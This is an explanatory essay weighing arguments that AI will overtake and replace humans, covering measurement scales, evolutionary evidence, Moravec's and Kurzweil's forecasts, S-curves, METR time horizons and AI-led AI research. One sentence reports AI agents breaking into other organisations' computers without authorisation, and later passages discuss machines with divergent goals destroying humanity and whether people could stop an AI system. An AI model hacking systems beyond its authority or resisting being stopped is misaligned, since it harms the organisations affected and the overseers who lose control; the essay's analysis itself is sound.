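*It's not Intelligence*, a critique of Harris's talk, gives a reason to doubt this. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine in antiquity, but nobody could yet make strong boilers, so he couldn't take the idea further. If inventions often have to wait for other inventions, a designer who is 10 per cent smarter may not get results even 10 per cent sooner.

### Steady on which scale

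Whether progress counts as steady depends on the scale used to measure it. A quantity that doubles every year goes 1, 2, 4, 8, so its yearly gains keep growing, but its logarithm to base 2 goes 0, 1, 2, 3, rising by one each year. Ability has no natural unit, and nobody knows what it would mean for one mind to be exactly twice as intelligent as another.

Suppose an AI system gets half its tasks wrong and then halves its error rate every year.

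| Measure | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% | Shrinks by half |
| Tasks per error | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Doubles |
| Logarithm (base 2) of tasks per error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Constant |

If people do 99 per cent of these tasks correctly, the system overtakes them in the sixth year on all of these measures. Changing the scale doesn't change who is ahead, as long as the new scale keeps everyone in the same order. Shrinking gains on a percentage score may therefore be due only to the limit of 100 per cent.

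Forecasts based on steady progress depend heavily on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a machine's score has risen from 25 to 50 in ten years and humans score 100. The machine would match humans in twenty years if it kept gaining 25 points a decade, in ten years if its score doubled again, and never if its gain halved every decade, because its score would then stay below 75. All three forecasts fit the same two measurements, so anyone who predicts a date from steady progress has to explain why progress should be steady on their scale and not on another.

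Chalmers has an additional problem because he wants to show that machines will become far more intelligent than people, and a logarithmic scale can make a huge lead look small. He responds by restricting his argument to measures that fit our ordinary sense of great intelligence.

*It's not Intelligence* also objects that Harris treats intelligence as a single scale. The essay separates computation, inventiveness and agency (having aims and plans of one's own), and finds a clear machine advantage only in computation. Its claims that AI had shown few signs of original thought and no agency are now out of date, since AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics and AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers without authorisation. But the distinction is still useful. Chalmers shows that his argument doesn't need a general measure of intelligence, because it can be based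 on specific capacities, such as programming, and on which others improve along with them. Machines would then overtake people in different capacities at different times, and the progress argument would work only if they did so in the capacities that keep people in control.

### What human evolution shows about the ceiling

Even steady progress would stop at a ceiling, so the argument also requires that any ceiling be above human level. Harris had already argued in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?* (2015) that matter can produce general intelligence, because the "1,200 cc of salty porridge inside our heads has managed it".

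Chalmers develops this into an argument about engineering. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, and people can plan, so they should be able to produce it much faster. He expects them to do so within centuries unless a disaster or a deliberate decision prevents it. Moravec had made a similar comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible before people managed it.

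This would bring machines only to human level. Chalmers thinks they would go further because people could probably improve whatever method had produced the machines. He makes an exception for simulating a human brain, since a more accurate simulation wouldn't be a more intelligent one. He also thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the highest possible level of intelligence.

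Harris argues that speed alone would be enough for machines to overtake humans. He estimates that electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biological ones, so a machine no smarter than a team of researchers could do 20,000 years of their work in a week. *It's not Intelligence* replies that nobody has shown that thinking gets faster in proportion to computation. Speed also helps less when progress depends on slow tests in the real world. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, which surpassed every human at chess after three hours of training against itself, with Waymo's self-driving cars. Waymo had to test each stage in field trials, and when the essay appeared, its cars still couldn't drive in snow after 20 years of development.

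Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, question whether our own evolution is good evidence that intelligence is easy to produce. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, any civilisation would find that evolution had produced it, because everyone who can ask the question lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. Evolution might therefore have needed luck that engineers can't expect to repeat.

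How much this weakens Chalmers's argument depends on an unresolved philosophical dispute. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

- **The Self-Sampling Assumption** tells you to reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Before you saw your room number, heads and tails were equally likely. A low number is a hundred times more likely after heads, so you should now favour heads by 100 to 1.
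- **The Self-Indication Assumption** adds that your existence is itself evidence that many people exist. This favours tails by 100 to 1 before you see the number, and the number then brings the odds back to even.

Under the second rule, our existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because far more observers like us would exist if it did. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no observation may seem objectionable. Under the first rule, we need evidence that we weren't bound to find.

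Other intelligent animals provide some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Intelligence had to evolve among our own ancestors for us to be here, but it didn't have to evolve anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses independently developed memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also use tools. This suggests that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal isn't extraordinarily hard. It doesn't show how hard it was to evolve the first nervous system, or to get from a crow's intelligence to a person's.

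The timing of evolution also supports the argument, because it limits how many unlikely steps intelligence could have needed. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed that intelligence required a few "hard steps". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that was unlikely to happen in the time available. If *n* hard steps all happened while a planet was habitable, the chance that they were complete within the first fraction *x* of that time is *x*ⁿ. Humans appeared after roughly four-fifths of the earth's habitable period. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing that early would be 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent, and with twenty it would be about 1 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution can't have needed hundreds of lucky breaks, and that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

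*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges the model and argues that something like humans was more likely to evolve than it implies, though not inevitable. If so, Chalmers's argument is stronger. But even a path that was easy for evolution may be impractical for engineers to copy. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate all the nervous systems in evolutionary history within a year. The best supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶. Engineers would have to find large shortcuts or a different method.

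### AI systems and human baselines in 2026

By 2026 people no longer had to rely on evolution for evidence about the ceiling, because they could compare AI systems with skilled humans directly. Chess programs had been better than people for many years, but Shulman and Bostrom rightly point out that the methods used in these programs don't carry over easily to other tasks. Comparisons in persuasion and forecasting are more informative, since both tasks draw on broad knowledge of the world.

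Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the AI systems were reliably more persuasive than experts, including world championship debaters. The experts were less persuasive even when they chose their topics, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. The AI systems were also about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

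The researchers attribute this advantage mainly to how quickly the AI could produce large amounts of information. When they limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. This supports Harris's point that a machine can outdo people through speed without having better ideas, although the experiments covered only written conversations.

AI forecasting improved quickly during the year. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that humans were still ahead and projected that AI could overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI level with "superforecasters", the best human forecasters, on a changing set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won Metaculus's seasonal tournament for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now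 beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The tournament doesn't directly test the February projection, because the projection was about standard AI models given a fixed prompt and many of the strongest entrants were built by specialised companies. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of those companies, compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches and says they don't establish that AI is as good as people. It also reports that AI forecasters are sometimes overconfident, misapply probability and miss connections that people notice. The experts consulted for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI still did worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

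*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, says that some of their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be. This may be premature for forecasting, because some events are unpredictable for everyone. The ceiling on performance could therefore be not far above the best humans, and AI would then catch up without getting far ahead. AI's results in written persuasion and ordinary forecasting make a ceiling below human level implausible for those tasks, as it has long been for chess. They are weaker evidence about tasks such as driving, where machines have to learn from slow and expensive trials.

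### Whether humans stand still

The third premise of the progress argument is that human ability stays constant. Chalmers makes this true by definition. He sets the human baseline at current standards and counts people with brain implants as partly artificial. Machines could then surpass the humans of 2010 without surpassing the people of their own time. If humans in the earlier example gained 3 points a year while machines gained 5, the gap of 40 would take twenty years to close instead of eight, and it would never close if both gained 5.

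Unaided brains probably can't keep up with steadily improving machines for long. Chalmers discusses enhancing them with drugs, surgery, genetic changes and education, but expects anything built around a biological core to have limits. It is less clear that machines would overtake people who have tools. *It's not Intelligence* argues that if machines without aims of their own can supply speed and inventiveness, people can use those machines too, so a rebellious AI would have no natural advantage.

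This is a good reply as long as people can judge what their tools produce. Top forecasters already use AI to find information and support their own analysis, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* says an AI can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take the author a week. Someone with half an hour to approve the result can't redo that week's work. If they accept whatever the machine recommends, the pair is no more capable than the machine alone, and the person shares the credit mostly in name.

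### From overtaking to replacing

The fourth premise, that machines replace whatever they surpass, is false of chess players, and predictions based on it have failed elsewhere. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outdo them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, has since hired 55 per cent more radiologists, and that Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. The case shows that it is risky to infer the loss of a profession from progress at one part of its work, though radiologists might still lose their jobs if machines could do all of it.

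Harris adds a claim about conflict to the fourth premise. He fears that machines far more competent than people could destroy humanity if the two had even slightly different goals, much as people destroy ants when they put up a building. No rate of progress would establish this claim. The comparison is also less bleak than he intends, because people kill ants where they want to build but leave enormous numbers elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that ants make up 15 to 20 per cent of the mass of all land animals. But humans would be as safe as ants only if machines wanted as little of humans' land as people want of ants' land.

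Musk worried that people would become "like a pet or like the house cat" to AI. In that case people would survive but lose control, and how well they lived would depend on the AI.

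## Where exponential extrapolation holds and where it fails

To get a date from the progress argument, someone has to choose a trend and extend it. Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did this with computing power, and many of their forecasts are now old enough to check.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

The price of computing had been falling for most of a century, but Moravec also needed to know how much computing would match a human brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, worked this out from the eye:

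1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so doing the retina's work takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take about 100 trillion instructions a second.

He expected computers costing about $1,000 to reach this in the 2020s. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in 1974 he thought a trillion operations a second would be enough, and that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised the figure to 10 trillion, which he expected in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030.

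The hardware Moravec predicted arrived on time or early. In 2017 Nvidia sold a $699 graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, that could do about 11 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Its RTX 4090 of 2022 could do about 83 trillion and cost $1,599. Such cards reach these speeds only on work that can be split into many parallel parts, as AI work can. Moravec also foresaw that large computers would train programs and cheap machines would run the copies, as they do now.

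Still, a gaming computer doesn't think like a person. Moravec's figure assumes very efficient programs, which don't come with the hardware. His other claim, that AI improves as fast as researchers get better hardware, has held up well. But he doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person, and developers didn't wait for prices to fall. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Prices fell much more slowly, so most of the increase came from buying more chips and running them for longer.

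### Kurzweil's accelerating returns

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" covers technology in general. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he says that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of its first years. The arithmetic is roughly right. Doubling every ten years gives about 15,000 years of progress in a century if the rate rises smoothly, and about 20,000 if each decade's final rate is applied to the whole decade. But nobody can check whether the rate has doubled, because there is no way to measure a year of progress.

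Ray Kurzweil's dated forecasts are easier to test, though neither date has arrived. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his prediction that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can. He expects the "Singularity" by 2045, when people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The 2029 forecast looks much less eccentric than it once did, since AI has already overtaken experts at written persuasion, but doing everything a human can is a demanding standard.

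In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) expected scientists to work out within about twenty years how all the brain's several hundred regions operate. That period has just ended and they haven't done so. AI improved mainly through training on data instead.

In the same reply he put the computing power needed to simulate the brain's functions at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and used the higher figure to be cautious. The 2022 graphics card almost reaches the lower figure and falls short of the higher one by a factor of about 120. But a hundredfold error in the target moves the date by less than seven years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, and by about 13 if it doubles every two years. This is why Moravec could get a useful date from a crude comparison with the retina.

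### The Countdown to Singularity

Kurzweil's best-known chart, "Countdown to Singularity", from his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), plots milestones in the history of life and technology. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points lie close to a straight line, with the time between milestones shrinking towards the present.

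One version of the chart uses 28 milestones collected by Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. These are some of the dates that Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, lists:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years until the next milestone | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 57% |
| Agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 43% |
| The wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 50% |
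| The industrial revolution | 223 | 123 | 55% |

Each gap is about half the milestone's age. A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), shows that list makers could produce this pattern whatever happened in history. Suppose someone picks events from a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, which spreads them evenly over logarithmic time. The gaps are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so each is 90 per cent of the earlier event's age. In general, if each event is *k* times closer to the present than the one before, an event of age *t* has a gap of *t*(1 − 1/*k*) after it, and

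log(gap) = log(*t*) + log(1 − 1/*k*).

A list of important events forms a straight line on Kurzweil's logarithmic axes if it has as many events between 10 and 100 years ago as between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on. People tend to choose events this way because they know and care more about recent ones. The chart would therefore look the same whether or not the acceleration was real.

Modis admits his data are weak. He supplied the dates for one of his source timelines himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a biology assignment a professor posted online. He also wonders whether the acceleration is an illusion of memory. Someone had told him to add Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he doubted anyone would think so in a thousand years.

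Kevin Drum of the Washington Monthly noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. He extended the line to the month before he wrote, where it implied that world-changing inventions should be arriving about a week apart. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published in The Technium, Kevin Kelly added that someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

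Kelly is right only if people in 1800 would have chosen different events. Modis's dates put the Renaissance 339 years before 1800 and the industrial revolution 23 years before it. The gap between the two is 93 per cent of the Renaissance's age in 1800, so the points would not have fallen on a straight line. To get one, people in 1800 would have had to add a recent event, such as the invention of the hot-air balloon. They may well have done so, since balloons probably seemed as important to them as Facebook did to Modis's acquaintance.

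Kurzweil replied that a plot with two logarithmic axes can't be extrapolated. His rule allows extending a straight line only if time is on a linear axis, the other axis is logarithmic, and the forecaster has checked that growth won't run into a limit. This is a good rule, and Moravec's graph of computing power follows it. But Drum had extended the line only to the present, when the missing inventions should already have been visible. Kurzweil's rule also means that the chart, though called a countdown, can't be used to predict when anything will happen.

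*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) fits the same milestones with a hyperbola rather than an exponential. In this fit, the number of milestones per year is about 2.05 divided by the years left until 2029. Unlike an exponential, a hyperbola becomes infinite on a definite date. The fit is almost perfect, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because events spread evenly over logarithmic time lie exactly on a hyperbola. Korotayev expects change to start slowing around 2029, not to become infinite.

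In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population, which implied that the population would become infinite in 2026. The curve fitted past population very well, but the actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

### Modis's forecast of a slowdown

Modis holds that every natural growth process eventually follows an S-curve, and he expected several of these processes to level off soon. His forecasts should be tested in the same way as Kurzweil's.

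| Modis's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AIDS will level off at about 2.3% of American deaths in the 1990s | It did, and then declined |
| American economic growth will slow progressively from 2013 | Growth was about 2.5% in 2014 and 2.8% in 2024 |
| Internet use outside the US and EU will stop at 33% for some years | About two thirds of the whole world was online by 2024 |
| Transistors per chip will rise at most eightfold above the level of 2012 | Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 had 80 billion, about 26 times as many as Intel's Poulson of 2012 |
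| The next world-shaking milestone will come around 2033 | Open, though many people would say AI has already provided it |

The chip comparison is slightly unfair, because Modis tracked Intel's processors and the H100 is a graphics chip. But the exponential he fitted to his milestones did worse. It put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022.

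Modis's real success was his AIDS forecast. He credits the slowdown to society's unconscious ability to control threats, but an epidemic slows anyway as it runs out of people likely to catch it. His curve for Internet use had a ceiling far below the number of potential users. He had taken that ceiling from the shape of the data, without a separate reason to think growth would stop there.

### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

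Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every period. Two other quantities start the same way but follow S-curves, with ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000. After *n* periods, an S-curve with ceiling *K* has reached *K*/(1 + (*K* − 1)/2ⁿ).

| Periods | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
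| 16 | 65,536 | 8,676 | 985 |

After five periods, the lower S-curve is only 3 per cent below the exponential, and few measurements of technology are accurate enough to detect that difference. After 12 periods, the exponential is about five times as high as the lower S-curve. Data from the first five periods would have fitted any of the three curves, and an S-curve with a ceiling of a million would have fitted equally well.

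Modis calculates that the exponential is 15 per cent above the S-curve when growth has reached 13 per cent of its ceiling, and he thinks this is where people can tell the two apart. He also claims that a process can't seriously affect society before it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. If so, any trend that is already changing the world has at most about 14 times further to grow. Transistor counts refute this, because personal computers were already changing office work in 1993, when Intel's Pentium had 3.1 million transistors, and Nvidia's H100 has more than 25,000 times as many.

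A long history of progress doesn't prove that no ceiling is near. Airspeed records rose for decades as jets replaced propellers, then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) points out that an engineer could have predicted the limit of the last engines, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay to develop better ones. Both would have relied on knowledge of engines and budgets that a graph of past records doesn't contain.

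### The effort behind a steady trend

An exponential trend can also continue only because people put more and more work into it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued because companies increased their research effort enough to compensate. At 2014 productivity, the research effort of 1971 would have taken about 36 years to double the number of transistors on a chip, instead of two.

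Other fields show the same pattern. Thorstad cites a study in which a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first.

Thorstad uses this evidence against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are far more intelligent than people. Such an explosion would require rapid growth for a long time, and he thinks AI systems doing research would run out of easy ideas just as human researchers do, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. He also expects bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

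Thorstad's opponents can accept that ideas get harder to find, and he acknowledges that several of them already include this in their models. They can reply that successful AI research would produce more AI researchers, whereas better chips didn't produce more chip engineers. Moore's law illustrates how strong this reply could be. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while the research effort needed to sustain this doubled only about four times. If chips could have done the research themselves, the supply of researchers would have grown much faster than the need for them.

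This reply works only if AI can take over nearly all the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research it gets out of each unit of computing power. Improving efficiency alone eventually stops helping, because the tasks that AI can't do limit overall progress. The paper also criticises a standard model for implying that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models.

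Thorstad's argument is effective against forecasts of runaway growth in a few months. The progress argument doesn't need runaway growth, but rising inputs are a problem for it too. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, the price of computation halves every two years, and developers keep using five times as much computation each year. In a little over nine years, one training run would cost $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world economy. Either the growth in computation has to slow before then, or AI has to make the world far richer.

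### AI trends in 2026

METR, a research organisation, publishes the most widely cited trend in AI ability. It times skilled people on 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, and estimates each AI system's time horizon, which is how long a task takes those people when the system has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. The horizon was about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

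The doubling time depends on the period chosen. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found 196 days for the whole series since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. If the horizon was 16 hours in spring 2026 and doubles every seven months, as METR originally estimated, it would reach a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, in roughly two years. If it doubles every 89 days, it would get there in about ten months.

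These figures are getting less reliable as AI systems become able to do nearly all the tasks used to test them. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and that the results now depend more on modelling choices.

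Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that METR had no valid human times for 29 per cent of the tasks and used expert estimates instead. They also find that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

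Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks and has no natural unit. GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, scores 167. The index has risen in nearly a straight line, by about 15 points a year since 2024, whereas the time horizon has risen exponentially. The two can describe the same progress on different scales. But Epoch found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

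### Forecasters who expected less

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data on AI time horizons and found that growth had passed its midpoint on 6 June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its midpoint height, and GPT-5 reached about three and a half hours two months after the midpoint, so the ceiling could hardly have been above seven hours. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model released exceeded the forecast. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, also in February 2026.

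The S-curve had fitted the earlier data much better than METR's exponential by one measure, the squared error in minutes. But that measure gives most of the weight to the newest models. A 10 per cent error on a three-hour horizon is 18 minutes, more than four times GPT-4's horizon. Ge and colleagues concede that comparing the fits this way is unfair and say they only wanted to show that a plateau was plausible.

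They also offer a better model, in which ability is the product of two S-curves, one for basic language models and one for the step-by-step reasoning that developers added in 2024. When one technology levels off, another can keep the total growing, as jets did for airspeed. This model diverges from METR's exponential only after July 2026, and METR's plot ends in May, so the data can't yet show which is right. The model's plateau depends on nobody finding a third technology of similar importance.

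Even a specialist who believed in exponential progress guessed too low. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), written by someone who works at METR, describes a January prediction that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. That was already above the long-run trend, but after Opus 4.6 came out, the writer raised the guess to over 100 hours. The time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 was uncertain, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once.

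The same essay argues that time horizons will probably not mean much beyond a few weeks. Unlike an hour of debugging, a year-long project can usefully be divided into shorter jobs for a team. An AI system that could reliably do two weeks of work might therefore manage much longer projects by splitting them up, although deciding how to split them is itself hard.

### AI research done by AI

If AI is speeding up its own development, past trends could understate future growth. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic also claims that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Reuters, 2026). The February and August figures are based on ratings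 by Anthropic's own models.

Having AI write most of the code doesn't make research several times faster. If coding took half of a team's time and AI made it instant, the team would work only twice as fast. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has an automated "research intern" for tasks of a few days, but that people still set the priorities. In an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results.

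Epoch's index doesn't yet show a further acceleration. It rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to its rate since 2024. This doesn't prove that AI contributes little. Bloom's work on chips shows that keeping progress on trend can take more and more effort, and AI may now be supplying part of that effort. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that growth of this kind usually slows long before it becomes infinite, but that nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for AI research.

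### How far ahead a trend can reach

Astral Codex Ten suggests that people who don't understand what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more. If the current period of AI progress began in 2019, the rule gives it a 78 per cent chance of lasting at least another two years, 26 per cent for another twenty, and 7 per cent for another century.

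The long-range figures depend mostly on the starting date chosen for the trend, and that choice is arbitrary. Moravec's graph of computing power begins in 1900, and a trend of that age would have a 56 per cent chance of lasting another century. Moving the starting date back to 1900 raises the chance of lasting another two years only from 78 to 98 per cent. Extrapolation is therefore a reasonable way to forecast AI over a few years, and recent forecasters who expected the trend to bend did worse than those who extended it.

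Even a reliable forecast of the time horizon wouldn't settle whether AI will replace humans. A horizon of 10,000 hours would mean an AI system could do software work that would take one person about five years. It wouldn't determine who decides what software the system writes, or whether people could stop the system.
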